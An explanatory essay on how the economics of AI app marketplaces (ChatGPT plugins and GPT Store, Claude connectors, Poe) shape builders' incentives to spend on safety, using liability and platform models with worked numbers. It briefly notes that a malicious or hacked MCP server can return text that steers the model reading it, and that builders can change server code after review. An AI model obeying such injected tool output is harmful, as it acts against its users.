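# How app-store economics of AI platforms shape safety incentives for builders

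## What AI app marketplaces are and how they developed

An AI app marketplace is a catalogue of add-ons for an AI product such as ChatGPT or Claude. Outside firms and individuals make the add-ons, and the company behind the product decides which ones to list. The user or the AI model then picks one when a task calls for it. The term "AI app" covers all of these add-ons, including custom chatbots, plugins, connectors, skills and character bots.

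The news agency AFP compared AI marketplaces to phone app stores in a September 2026 report on OpenAI's plans, Digital Journal's *ChatGPT maker wants to be the App Store for AI* (2026). On either kind of marketplace, an app can leak a customer's files or give someone dangerous advice. How much its maker spends on preventing that depends a good deal on how the marketplace pays makers, which apps it shows people, how easily a rival can copy the work, what reviewers check, and who bears the cost when something goes wrong.

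### The four parties

The model provider trains and runs the language model. The platform runs the marketplace and the product around it. The builder makes the AI app and offers it in the marketplace. The user makes a request and gets the result.

One company often fills two of these roles. OpenAI is both model provider and platform for ChatGPT, and Anthropic is both for Claude. This has a safety benefit, because the company that lists an app can also train its model to refuse bad requests that come through the app. It also makes the builder dependent on a single company for customers and for most of the product's behaviour. The roles are separate for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that works with whichever model its user connects, so the people who run its catalogue of skills don't control the model that reads them.

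Platforms also build their own tools. OpenAI introduced document, spreadsheet and slide tools inside ChatGPT at its developer conference in September 2026. *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026) described them as meant to replace Google Docs, Microsoft Word and Notion. Anyone who offers a document tool in ChatGPT now competes with the company that decides where the tool appears.

"Builder" covers companies such as Spotify and Booking.com as well as hobbyists, who could make a custom chatbot for ChatGPT without coding skills, as OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store* advertised. Booking.com has a brand and assets to lose, which hobbyists mostly lack.

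In a workplace, an administrator often chooses which apps employees use. According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, administrators can disable an app for the whole organisation or install it automatically for every eligible member, so an employee whose data passes through an app may never have chosen it.

### What builders make

| Kind of AI app | What the builder supplies | Where it runs | What it can do |
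|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | Instructions, reference files, optional links to outside services | In ChatGPT, on OpenAI's model | Answer in a set role, consult the files, call the linked services |
| Skill | A folder of written instructions, sometimes with code | The model reads the text; any code runs on the platform's or the user's machine | Take the model through a set procedure |
| MCP server (a "connector" in Claude) | A working service with tools and data | Usually on the builder's own servers | Read and change things in outside accounts, within the permissions the user grants |
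| Plugin (OpenAI's 2026 term) | A package of skills, MCP tools or both | Partly in ChatGPT, partly on the builder's servers | Everything a skill or MCP server can do, sometimes with its own screens |
| Character bot | A persona: a name, a description, an opening line | On the platform's model | Hold an open-ended conversation in character |

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for giving models tools and data. OpenAI has changed its terms for MCP integrations enough to cause confusion. In 2025 it used "app" for an integration built on MCP. It now uses "app" for the connection to one service, such as Slack, and "plugin" for the package that a user installs. Alpic, an MCP vendor, pointed out that a plugin only bundles features ChatGPT already offered separately. The bundle includes a skill, which tells ChatGPT how and when to use the integration so that the user doesn't have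 to.

Skills are the most portable of these. Google and Microsoft build theirs on the same file format, SKILL.md, according to Comms With AI's *Custom GPTs and Gems to Skills*, a guide for communications teams. In principle, a builder can write one skill folder and offer it to users of several rival assistants, and anyone who copies the folder can do the same.

The most important distinction for safety is between apps that only produce text and apps that act. A GPT made of instructions alone can mislead someone, perhaps badly, but a plugin connected to a brokerage account can lose their money. OpenAI's help page for plugins already warns, in an entry about the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, that a chat response alone does not confirm a completed trade and that disconnecting the plugin will not cancel an order the user has already submitted.

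### The path of one request

Suppose a user has connected a property-listings app, like the Zillow app that OpenAI showed off in 2025, and asks for two-bedroom homes under a certain price. The request travels roughly like this:

1. The builder's MCP server has already given ChatGPT a list of its tools. Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of the inputs it accepts. ChatGPT places this text where the model can read it.
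2. The model compares the user's message with the descriptions. If a tool fits, the model writes a structured call: the tool's name, the city, the number of bedrooms, the maximum price.
3. ChatGPT may ask the user to approve the call, and then sends it to the builder's server.
4. The builder's code runs on the builder's computers, searches the database and returns the listings.
5. The model reads the listings as further text and writes a reply. ChatGPT can show an interactive map beside it.

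Nobody in this chain sees the whole exchange. The builder receives the call, including whatever parts of the user's message the model put into it, but not necessarily the rest of the conversation. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* states that builders cannot view individual conversations with their GPTs. OpenAI holds the conversation but does not audit or control how the outside services behind a GPT use or store what they receive. Keeping conversations from builders protects privacy, but the builder of a GPT that gives harmful advice may have no way to find out unless someone complains.

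Step 5 is also vulnerable. The model receives both the server's output and the user's instructions as text through the same channel, so a malicious or hacked server can return text that steers the model.

### ChatGPT's marketplaces, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI has opened, closed and renamed its marketplaces several times. In 2023 it launched ChatGPT plugins, which linked ChatGPT to outside tools and services. When it announced custom GPTs that November, its documentation included a short notice that a GPT marketplace would replace the plugin store, which is how builders on OpenAI's forum found out. In the thread *Are plugins no longer available?*, one builder who made plugins for clients worried that brands and customers would be "left in the wind" before the new store opened. OpenAI stopped new plugin conversations on 19 March 2024 and shut the system down on 9 April, according to *What Happened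 to ChatGPT Plugins?* (Timms, 2026).

The GPT Store opened in January 2024. OpenAI reported that users had made over 3 million GPTs in the two months since the announcement, a figure that includes private experiments. The store had a leaderboard and categories such as writing and education, and OpenAI promised to pay US builders according to usage. Januschewsky (2026), in *Custom GPTs werden abgeschaltet*, cites an estimate by the firm Originality.ai of about 159,000 active GPTs in the store a few weeks later. If that estimate is about right, roughly one GPT in twenty was active and publicly available, which is still a large catalogue for any team to review.

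In October 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK* (2025) announced a software kit, built on MCP, that let companies put interactive versions of their services into ChatGPT conversations and connect them to their own backends. The launch included seven partners (Booking.com, Canva, Coursera, Expedia, Figma, Spotify and Zillow), and OpenAI offered builders access to more than 800 million ChatGPT users. ChatGPT could suggest apps during conversations from the first day. On 17 December 2025, OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025) announced that submissions were open to everyone and that OpenAI had added a searchable directory.

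*OpenAI Plan for ChatGPT Super App Hobbled by Gatekeeping, Gripes* (Bloomberg Law, 30 March 2026), which drew on Bloomberg's interviews with app makers, described a sluggish first six months. ChatGPT had more than 300 app integrations by then, but users had to look for them, and hesitant partner companies had limited what their own apps could do. App makers have their own reasons to complain about a platform, but the partners' hesitation is harder to dismiss. It is also understandable, because a booking site that puts its whole service into ChatGPT gives its customers one less reason to visit the site itself.

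In July 2026 OpenAI reorganised again, merging the ChatGPT apps with a separate set of plugins it had been building for Codex, its coding agent. According to Composio's *10 Best ChatGPT Plugins I'm Using in 2026*, the old app directory moved into a new Plugin Directory on 9 July.

The latest changes came at OpenAI's developer conference on 29 September 2026. Plugin extensions let builders put something close to a full application inside ChatGPT, with its own sidebar entry, panels that stay open during a conversation, and viewers for particular file types. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI ChatGPT 插件扩展升级*, also reported a redesigned submission process, changes to how ChatGPT ranks and recommends plugins, and support for events, so that a new task on a project board, for example, can start ChatGPT working while the user is away. According to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), the audience had by then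 reached 1.2 billion weekly users.

On the same day, OpenAI launched Marketplace, a catalogue where large corporate customers can spend part of the money they have already committed to OpenAI on approved software from partners. It opened with 32 partners, according to *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026). Marketplace is separate from the Plugin Directory, where ordinary builders still reach ordinary users.

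The GPT Store is still running in early December 2026, but OpenAI plans to retire GPTs on 11 December, with extensions into February 2027 for certain government and enterprise customers. Trade outlets had reported the plan by early October, as in Campus Technology's *OpenAI Discontinuing Custom GPTs and Moving to Plugin Architecture* (2026). People with personal accounts have been unable to create or publish GPTs since at least August, as a builder noted in the forum thread *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026).

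Builders can convert a GPT into a plugin, which keeps its instructions, reference files and connected apps. The conversion drops the builder's custom connections to outside services, the public link and the sharing settings. Every converted plugin starts out private, and OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* warns that access to a public GPT does not guarantee access to its replacement. So builders who spent nearly three years earning a reputation in the GPT Store lose the audience they built there.

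OpenAI's original plugins lasted about a year, the GPT Store nearly three years, and the app directory under seven months before OpenAI merged it into its successor. Careful safety work tends to benefit builders slowly, through reputation and avoided disasters, so someone deciding in 2026 whether to pay for a security audit of a ChatGPT plugin can reasonably wonder whether the listing will exist in 2028.

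### Marketplaces outside OpenAI

Anthropic's Connectors Directory, a catalogue of MCP servers, is the closest counterpart. One listing reaches Claude users on the web, desktop and phone, and in the coding tool Claude Code. Anyone on a paid plan can submit a connector for Anthropic to review, and the directory divides listings into verified and community connectors. Every listed connector is automatically eligible for in-chat suggestions. Users can also attach custom connectors that aren't in the directory, and these run on the same infrastructure, so a builder who isn't listed loses visibility but can still reach users.

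ClawHub, the public registry of skills for OpenClaw, is one of the more open marketplaces. People publish skills there themselves, and users run them on their own machines, often with access to their files and accounts. On Character.AI, by contrast, users write personas for other users to talk to. The product is the conversation itself, usually with no outside service involved. A builder supplies a few paragraphs of text, and the platform's model generates the persona's replies.

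In a move similar to OpenAI's, Google plans to replace Gems, its version of custom chatbots, with skills, starting no earlier than March 2027.

### How these differ from a phone app store

Phone users open an app by tapping its icon, but in ChatGPT the model uses an installed plugin whenever it looks relevant to the request. The model may also suggest plugins the user has never heard of. Its choice is limited because the user still decides what to install and which permissions to grant, but people grant permissions freely. Composio, which sells integration software, describes users who connect eleven plugins in an evening and use only one a week later, while the other ten keep their access. Builders therefore have to appeal to both the user and the model, which selects plugins largely based on the descriptions builders write.

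A phone app's behaviour also comes mostly from its own code, whereas much of an AI app's behaviour comes from the platform's model, which the platform can swap at any time. OpenAI retired its GPT-5.1 models on 11 March 2026 in both ordinary chats and GPTs, and GPTs switch automatically to a similar current model when theirs is retired. The August forum thread is an example of what can happen. The builder reported that a GPT failed to reuse data from an outside service on the user's next turn, and could reproduce the fault after the GPT-5.6 rollout. A swap can also make safety tests out of date, because a builder may carefully check a medical GPT against one model and then find it running on another they didn't choose, which could be safer or less safe.

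A phone app store inspects a package of code and inspects each new version. Phone apps also load content from remote servers, but most of an MCP server's working code stays on the builder's computers. The marketplace lists an address, and the builder can change the code behind it the day after approval, as can someone who hacks the builder or buys the company. The address can change too. Anthropic treats this as routine, and existing users stay connected to the old address until they remove the connector and add it again. Skills are more stable after review, since a folder of text stays the same until someone uploads a new version, but its instructions can tell the model to fetch content from the web.

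## How a builder decides what to spend on safety

Take a builder who has a working AI app and is deciding how much money and time to put into making it safer. Call the yearly amount s. The chance that the app does serious harm in a given year is p(s), which falls as s rises, steeply at first and then more slowly. If the harm happens, the builder loses L. A builder who cares only about money will choose the s that makes this sum as small as possible:

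s + L·p(s)

The builder keeps spending on safety as long as each extra dollar reduces its expected loss, L·p(s), by more than a dollar. But other people usually bear most of the harm. If H is the total harm to everyone, the best level of spending for society is the s that minimises s + H·p(s). When L is smaller than H, the builder spends too little.

Safety also affects sales. Let R(s) be what the builder earns from the app in a year after the platform takes its share. The builder now wants to make this as large as possible:

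R(s) − s − L·p(s)

Pay, ranking and copying mostly affect R. Pay determines how much an extra user is worth to the builder. Ranking determines whether a safer app gets any extra users, and a clone may then take them away. R can also fall as s rises. A confirmation step before each payment will lose some impatient customers, and if builders are paid for engagement, a character bot that suggests ending a long conversation costs its builder money. Liability rules and the threat of removal from the marketplace affect L.

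### A $1,000 safeguard

Suppose an app has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 million harm, perhaps by leaking its customers' files. A yearly security check costs $1,000 and cuts that chance to 0.5%. Expected harm falls from $10,000 a year to $5,000, so the check is worth five times its price.

If the builder owns only $20,000 in total, that is the most anyone can collect. Spending $1,000 on safety then reduces the builder's expected loss from $200 a year to $100, so the builder would need another $900 from some other source to break even.

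A builder with more assets has more reason to run the $1,000 check. It pays for itself once the builder has $200,000 to lose, because half a percent of $200,000 is $1,000. That assumes every victim sues and wins. If only one harm in five ends in payment, a builder needs the full $1 million in assets just to break even.

Extra sales could also close the gap. If each customer is worth $5 a year, the check has to bring in 180 new customers. If the platform keeps a 30% commission, the builder needs 258. If a clone then takes half of the new customers, the check has to attract twice as many. If the app is free and the platform pays nothing for usage, no number of new users will close the gap.

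A builder who would lose the listing after an incident risks future profits as well as savings. Those profits would need to be worth $180,000 to make up the $900, which is a lot for a small app in a catalogue that may not last two years. Future profits are also lower because apps are cheap to copy.

The remaining options are a requirement or a subsidy. If the platform requires the check, the builder will pay for it only if the app earns more than about $1,100 a year, enough to cover the check and the remaining $100 of expected loss. Apps that earn less will disappear, including free ones that people find very useful. A $900 subsidy would keep them and reduce expected harm by $5,000.

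### Builders who can't pay

A person or firm is judgment-proof if they have too few assets to pay for the harm they cause. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyses how this affects precautions, using the same sum of prevention cost and expected loss. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 judgment the same as a $30,000 one.

Builders therefore take too little care, as with the security check, and also offer risky apps that they shouldn't offer at all. Without the check, the app costs its builder only $200 a year in expected losses, so the builder gains by offering it if it earns more than that. Counting everyone's losses, the app costs $6,000 a year even with the check: $1,000 for the check and $5,000 in remaining harm. If the builder and users together value it at less than $6,000 a year, it shouldn't be offered. Requiring the check solves the first problem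 but not the second, because the builder still doesn't pay for the remaining harm. Shavell makes the same point about safety regulation in general.

The builder's decision also depends on the form of liability. Under strict liability, people pay for the harm they cause however careful they were, while under negligence they pay only if they took less than reasonable care. Shavell showed that people need fewer assets to have an incentive to take proper care under negligence, because being careful frees them from liability altogether. If a court treats the security check as reasonable care, buying it removes a 1% risk of losing everything, whereas under strict liability it only halves that risk. The check then pays for itself at $100,000 in assets instead of $200,000. For the builder with $20,000, it still costs $800 more than it saves in expected liability.

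Poorer builders have little reason to buy insurance. A fair premium for $1 million of cover would be $10,000 a year without the check, and 98% of that would pay for losses the builder would never have borne. Compulsory insurance could work if the insurer can see what precautions the builder takes, because the premium would then drop by $5,000 for anyone who buys the $1,000 check. If the insurer can't see them, Shavell found that compulsory full cover makes things worse, because builders no longer risk even their own savings and so take no care. Insurers may struggle to monitor precautions for AI apps. They can confirm that a security check took place, but the builder of an MCP server can change its code the next day.

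Requiring every builder to hold minimum assets is cruder, because it shuts out people who could easily cover the expected harm of $5,000 a year but don't have $1 million. Without a minimum, builders can partly choose their own L. US states typically set no minimum capital for forming a company, as Shavell noted, so a builder with $500,000 in savings can offer the app through a company that owns $20,000.

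### Safety that users can't see

Extra sales would be the most convenient source of the missing $900 because nobody would have to enforce anything, but they depend on users noticing that the app is safer.

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained what happens when buyers can't judge quality. Suppose the quality of used cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so buyers value the cars more than their owners do. But buyers can't tell the cars apart. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, which is less than the price. The same happens at every other price, so no cars are sold.

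Free apps have no price to collapse, but they share the basic problem of the used-car market. Users who can't tell a careful builder from a careless one judge both by the average app, so all the builders share the reward for one builder's care. Suppose one builder's security check makes users a little more trusting, and the 500 apps in its category together earn $9,000 more. The builder who paid for the check gets about $18 of that. The problem is arguably worse for AI apps than for used cars, because a car's owner soon finds out that it is a lemon, while someone whose files leaked may never learn which app leaked them.

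Akerlof listed several institutions that help. One is a guarantee, though a guarantee from a builder with $20,000 is worth at most $20,000. Another is a brand, which lets customers punish bad quality by not coming back. A third is licensing, and a platform's "verified" badge could do a similar job if reviewers actually check for safety before awarding it. All three turn hidden safety into something users can act on, which is necessary for R(s) to rise with s.

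### What the platform gains from more builders

A platform could refuse builders who have few assets and no safeguards. Whether it wants to depends on how it makes money from builders and users.

*Two-Sided Markets* (Rochet and Tirole, 2005) defines a two-sided market as one where the number of transactions depends on both the total the platform charges and how it splits that total between the two sides. Video game console makers, for example, earned their money from game developers and treated players as a loss leader, while the makers of PC operating systems did the reverse.

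In the basic model of Rochet and Tirole (2002), in *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets*, a monopoly platform's profit is

(u + b − c) × U(u) × B(b)

where u and b are what it charges users and builders per transaction, c is its cost, and U and B are the shares of each group willing to take part at those charges. The multiplication is what makes the split important. Suppose the platform moves ten cents of its charge from builders to users, and loses 10% of its users but gains 20% more builders. Transactions rise by 8%, since 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, although the total charge hasn't changed. The platform goes on shifting the charge until doing so no longer adds transactions.

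A platform short of apps has a good reason to let builders in cheaply. A required $1,000 safety check works much like a $1,000 fee on builders, and the platform will weigh the apps it loses against the users it gains from being safer. If users can't see that it is safer, it gains few. The platform won't count harm to people outside the marketplace unless someone makes it pay for that harm.

The split would not matter if builders could pass their costs on to users. Rochet and Tirole point out that this often fails when the payments would be tiny. A website that posts free content can't easily bill thousands of visitors for a rise in its traffic costs, so it posts less. The builder of a free AI app has much the same trouble billing users for the cost of a security check.

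### When the platform has to pay

Liability can extend to someone other than the person who caused the harm. Shavell thought this would reduce risk if that other party has assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. Platforms have plenty of assets and can remove an app.

*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) models a platform whose firms are either safe or harmful. Harmful firms earn more from each interaction with a user, but they cause harm more often, and the harm outweighs the extra earnings. Firms know their own type, but the platform doesn't. The platform charges firms a price per interaction and can pay for audits that catch some of the harmful ones. In the basic version of the model, audits never reject a safe firm, and users can't refuse an interaction, as with advertising on a social network.

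Some invented numbers show how it works. Say a safe builder earns $4 per use and has a 1% chance of causing a $100 harm. A harmful builder earns $6 and has a 10% chance. One builder in five is harmful. The outcome depends on how much of each $100 harm the builders themselves can pay:

| Builders can pay, per $100 of harm | If the platform isn't liable | If the platform is liable for enough of the rest |
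|---|---|---|
| Less than about $22 | It admits harmful builders and audits nobody | It audits, and removes some harmful builders |
| About $22 to $30 | It keeps its price low enough for harmful builders to join | It raises its price until they stay away |
| More than about $30 | Its price already keeps them away | Nothing changes |

Builders in the bottom row are solvent enough for ordinary liability to work. In the top row, which probably describes most hobbyists, harmful builders gain more from joining than safe ones do, so if the platform raised its price, the safe builders would leave first. Audits are the only tool left, and a platform that isn't liable has no reason to pay for them, because it makes money on harmful builders too.

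In this model, making the platform liable for all the harm is slightly too much, because it leads the platform to overspend on audits. Suppose the builders can't pay any damages. The platform charges $4 per use and expects to pay $10 in damages for each use of a harmful app, so it loses $6. Society loses only $4, because the harmful builder keeps $2 of profit. If the platform is liable for $80 of each $100 of harm, its loss is also $4, and it has the right incentive to audit. This result counts the harmful builder's profit as a benefit to society. Many people wouldn't count that profit if the builder is a scammer, in which case the platform should be liable for the full $100.

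The case for platform liability weakens when users can refuse to buy, as they can on a shopping site. Users who worry about harm pay less, which hurts the platform's revenue and gives it a reason to audit even without liability. Hua and Spier find that platform liability is unnecessary and sometimes harmful if users can see how hard the platform audits and take all the harm into account. If users can't see the audits, some liability helps even when they understand the risks perfectly.

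AI app marketplaces fall somewhere in between. Users agree to install a plugin but often not to each use of it, and leaked files may belong to a colleague who never agreed to anything. Few users can judge how thorough a platform's review is. So the conditions that favour some platform liability look fairly common. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, go further and argue that economics doesn't justify broad protection from liability, because platforms have financial reasons to admit bad actors and can monitor automatically.

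Fees and audits also work well together. In an extension of the model, the platform charges a non-refundable application fee instead of a price per use. Using the numbers above, and assuming builders can't pay for any harm they cause, a fee just under $4 per expected use still attracts safe builders. Harmful builders stay away if audits would catch slightly more than a third of them, because they would risk paying the fee and getting nothing in return. If the platform stops auditing, harmful builders come back.

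### When liability drives out useful builders

Platform liability can cost a marketplace good apps in at least three ways.

One is that the platform could owe more than it earns. With full liability for harm and audits that caught nobody, the platform above would still make money on the average use if one in five builders were harmful. If more than one in three were, it would lose money and would do better to close the whole catalogue, including the safe apps.

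Hua and Spier find that a platform whose audits sometimes reject safe firms will audit less, because it loses those firms' payments. The best level of liability is then at least as high as it would be if audits made no such mistakes. This argument depends on the platform earning something from each firm. A platform that takes no commission loses little by rejecting an obscure but useful app, so under heavy liability it might reject any app that looks doubtful.

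The third way involves the size of the audience. In *Platform Liability and Innovation*, Jeon, Lefouili and Madio (2021) study a platform, such as an app store, that takes a commission from innovators and from imitators who sell cheaper copies. Only some of the copies infringe the innovator's rights. Under a negligence rule, the platform avoids liability if it screens at a required level and removes the infringing copies it finds.

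More screening means fewer copies, so innovators earn more from each buyer. But buyers like cheap copies, and some leave the platform when the copies go. If an innovator's profit per buyer rises from $1.00 to $1.20 while the number of buyers falls from 1,000 to 800, total profit drops from $1,000 to $960. Some innovators then no longer find it worth building anything. In the model, whenever liability reduces innovation in this way, innovators, imitators, buyers and the platform are all worse off. If few buyers leave, innovation rises. The platform may also raise or lower its commission in response, depending on how sensitive each side is to it.

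Jeon and colleagues assume that copies are harmless and that buyers know what they are getting. A clone of an AI app that leaves out the original's safeguards breaks both assumptions, so removing the clone does more good than their model accounts for. Their warning applies better to platforms that also remove cheap, harmless alternatives as a precaution.

### What the calculation leaves out

It is a simplification to assume that builders care only about money, and a little concern for others changes the answer. In the earlier example, the $1,000 check is worth buying for the builder with $20,000 if that builder minds each dollar of other people's losses about as much as losing 18 cents. Many people probably care at least that much about harming their customers. But builders can act on that concern only when they know about a risk, and careless builders can still undercut careful ones.

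Reputation outside the marketplace also raises L. A scandal could cost a company like Booking.com more than the harm to the victims. L is then larger than H, and the company may leave out features that would be worth the risk.

Finally, p(s) also depends on the platform's language model. If the model stops half of the harmful outcomes, the chance of harm starts at 0.5% and the check lowers it to 0.25%. The check then prevents $2,500 of expected harm a year, which still justifies its price, but it saves the builder only $50. If the model stops 90%, the check costs more than the $500 of expected harm it prevents. So builders can reasonably spend little on safety when the platform has strong safeguards. But a builder usually can't measure those safeguards, and the platform can change them with its next model.

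## How builders are paid

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a general scheme that pays builders when people use their AI apps, and both companies restrict what builders can sell to users. Most builders who make money make it outside these platforms. OpenAI's original plan was quite different.

### Engagement pay in the GPT Store

When OpenAI announced GPTs in November 2023, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company would start by sharing part of its subscription revenue with builders (techyes, 2023). In January 2024 OpenAI promised to launch a revenue programme in the first quarter. It would first pay US builders, based on "user engagement" with their GPTs, but OpenAI put off explaining the criteria.

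Under engagement pay, users pay the platform a flat fee and the platform shares some of it with builders in proportion to use. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches GPT Store but revenue sharing is still to come* compared this to Spotify, which pays artists for each stream by its own formula, whereas developers on Apple's App Store set their own prices. It also asked how OpenAI would count engagement, including whether a daily user would count for more than a one-time visitor and whether use by a builder or a builder's colleague would count.

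The details of OpenAI's payment formula would have made a big difference to what builders did. If OpenAI paid by the message, a builder could earn more by having a GPT ask its questions one at a time. If it paid by the number of different users each month, longer conversations would earn nothing extra. If a builder's own use counted, the cheapest way to earn would be to run a script that chats with the GPT continuously.

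In March 2024 OpenAI said it was testing usage-based earnings with a small group of US builders, by invitation only. The reported terms included a $1,000 monthly minimum. If OpenAI guaranteed that amount, a builder whose usage was worth $300 a month had no financial reason to raise it to $600, so the pilot may have taught OpenAI little about how builders behave when their pay depends entirely on usage.

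OpenAI doesn't appear to have opened the programme to builders in general. In December 2025 VentureBeat reported that OpenAI had given few updates since its pledge, and said it had heard little from GPT builders about substantial revenue. In *Guidance for GPT Store builders outside the US*, on OpenAI's forum, Johannes asked whether the programme would reach France and Germany, in order to decide whether to keep building GPTs. Another user replied that OpenAI was not extending revenue sharing to anyone else. The reply wasn't an official statement, but OpenAI has not announced a general programme and will retire GPTs on 11 December.

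Some builders tried to charge users directly. On Product Hunt, *GPT Builder Tools by Top Road* advertised an add-on for people "tired of waiting" for OpenAI's revenue share. The add-on let a GPT take donations, subscriptions or a single payment for lifetime access.

### Poe's payments

Poe, a chatbot service owned by the question-and-answer company Quora, lets users chat with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, and with bots made by outside builders. Builders can set a price per message and earn a referral fee when a bot leads a new user to subscribe.

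Builders set their own prices, so there is no standard rate per message. A builder can choose a flat price on Poe's website or write code that prices each reply. Poe's *Bot Monetization API* explains the second method, which is still in beta. The bot reserves an estimated cost before it answers and charges the actual cost afterwards. Prices can be as low as a thousandth of a cent, and one code sample charges one cent for a basic message. Builders can also publish a rate card that explains the charges to users.

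Poe's referral fee has changed over time. When the programme launched, builders got a share of the revenue from each subscriber they brought in, according to PYMNTS's *Quora Launches Monetization for Creators of AI-Powered Bots*. Tech.co's *How to Make Money With Poe AI* gave the 2024 rate as up to $20 per new subscriber. Poe's introduction for builders still mentions the fee but gives no amount.

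A referral fee rewards a strong first impression and pays nothing more if the subscriber keeps using the bot, while a price per message rewards long conversations and return visits. In the earlier security-check example, a builder could cover the missing $900 with 45 referrals at $20 each or 90,000 messages at one cent each.

Poe's message prices have an advantage over the engagement pay that OpenAI promised, because users spend points from a limited balance and can see what it costs them when a bot drags out a conversation. In the GPT Store, another hour of chat would have earned the builder more at no extra cost to the subscriber. But Poe's prices restrain users only if they watch their balance, and a subscriber with plenty of points left may not.

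Poe also tries to cover the cost of running a bot. According to its *How we cover your costs*, Poe automatically pays for the model when one bot calls another through Poe's standard interface. A builder could therefore pay nothing to have a second model check each answer before the user sees it. This effectively subsidizes safety, though probably not deliberately. The builder would still have to pay for an outside audit.

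Builders can't be sure these payments will last. Laffaz's *Quora Cuts Staff Across Teams* reported that Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm, led a $75 million investment in Quora in early 2024, and that Quora put much of the money towards paying bot builders. Quora has since cut staff, and its chief executive wants Poe to support itself. A builder who buys an audit that takes two years of message income to pay off could lose money if Poe's finances weaken or the bot does poorly.

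### What ChatGPT plugins can sell

OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* allow builders to sell only physical goods. A plugin can help someone choose a lamp, but must normally send them to the builder's website to pay. It can't sell subscriptions, digital content, tokens or credits, even indirectly through a free version that leads to a paid one. OpenAI also bans ads inside plugins, and builders can't mention prices, free trials or discounts in a plugin's description.

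Companies with existing subscribers have slightly more options. A user can sign in to an account they already pay for and use whatever it includes. If a feature needs a more expensive plan, the plugin can explain that and link to a page describing the plans, but not to a page where the user can buy one. The builder also can't add a surcharge for using the service through ChatGPT, or offer a worse version of a feature than its own website does.

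So a subscription company has to provide each feature it offers at full quality and no extra charge, and it can't sign up new customers on the spot. But it can leave features out. This may help explain why, as Bloomberg Law reported, partner companies had limited what their apps could do by March 2026.

Builders had reason to expect looser rules. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT apps in October 2025, The Decoder reported in *Developers can now build and deploy both apps and agents directly* that options for subscriptions and one-time payments were coming. By December, OpenAI was still only exploring more ways for builders to earn money, and a year later the ban on digital sales remains.

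OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, a feature for payment inside ChatGPT, in autumn 2025 and quickly moved away from it, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). The guidelines still describe it as a beta for selected marketplace partners. Everyone else must use an external checkout.

External checkout has mixed effects on safety. The buyer sees the seller's own page before paying, and the plugin doesn't need to handle card details, which OpenAI forbids it to collect. But a company that processes payments sees refunds and disputed charges, which are early signs of a scam, and OpenAI gives up most of that information by sending buyers elsewhere. It also gives up the chance to take a commission, as Apple and Google do on many digital sales.

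### What changed in autumn 2026

OpenAI's September 2026 conference brought builders new ways to reach users. However, OpenAI announced no billing or revenue sharing comparable to a traditional app store's, according to TechCrunch, as cited in 張 (2026), *蘋果、Google小心了！OpenAI新功能發動奇襲，直指App Store商業模式*. Two of the announcements could still improve some builders' finances.

Marketplace is the catalogue for large corporate customers, and its partners include Adobe, Salesforce and the security company CrowdStrike. It is easier to sell to a company that has already set the money aside than to persuade it to find a new budget. Large companies also tend to ask about security before they buy, so a partner may win contracts by spending more on security. This rewards safety much more directly than anything in the Plugin Directory, but the reward goes to 32 partners, many of which had security teams long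 before they joined.

The other was Sign in with ChatGPT, which lets Plus and Pro subscribers use their ChatGPT allowance in 16 partner tools, including the note-taking app Notion and the coding agent Devin. OpenAI doesn't pay the builder, but the builder presumably saves on model costs when users bring their own allowance. Extra model calls for safety checks would then also cost the builder less, although they would use up users' allowances faster.

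In November OpenAI announced a wallet for its "dots", personal agents that keep working on their own cloud computers while the user is away (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). An agent can pay without seeing the user's card details, and every purchase requires a security check. The wallet is initially available to Pro subscribers in the United States. Owen (2026), in *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue*, cited a CNBC report that OpenAI takes no cut of these purchases at first, though they could eventually bring in revenue.

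The wallet helps merchants but does little for a builder who has nothing to sell. As long as OpenAI takes no cut, it loses no commission by blocking a suspicious seller. If it charged a fee, blocking a seller would mean losing commission, as in Hua and Spier's model, but the fee would also give OpenAI income to spend on investigating sellers.

### Claude connectors

Anthropic lists connectors in its directory for free and says it will never charge for inclusion. Its directory policy bars software that serves advertisements, sponsored content or paid product placements. The policy also bars software that transfers money or carries out financial transactions for users, unless Anthropic gives written permission. Builders therefore profit from a connector mostly by keeping customers who already pay them elsewhere, or by attracting new ones to their own sites.

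Free listing is good for hobbyists, but it lacks the deterrent effect of the application fee in Hua and Spier's model, because a rejected builder loses only the time spent applying.

Each source of income rewards some changes to an app and makes some safeguards expensive:

| How the builder benefits | A change that pays | A safeguard that may cost the builder money |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement pay | Longer or more frequent conversations | Suggesting that the user take a break |
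| Price per message | More messages, or a higher price for each | Refusing risky requests |
| Fee per new subscriber | A better first impression | Prominent warnings before the first use |
| Sales of physical goods | More completed orders | An extra confirmation before the purchase |
| Existing subscriptions | More renewals | Frequent requests to log in again |
| Corporate contracts | Satisfying the customer's purchasing and security staff | Restrictions that employees find annoying |
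| No income | Lower running costs | Any check that costs money per use |

### Does engagement pay reward compulsive products?

Paying builders for engagement could encourage them to make apps that are hard to put down, or that flatter people so they come back. Suppose a character bot receives a million messages a year and its builder earns one cent per message, or $10,000 in total. Adding a reminder to take a break would take almost no work, but if it cut messages by 10%, the builder would lose $1,000 a year, as much as the security check cost in the earlier example.

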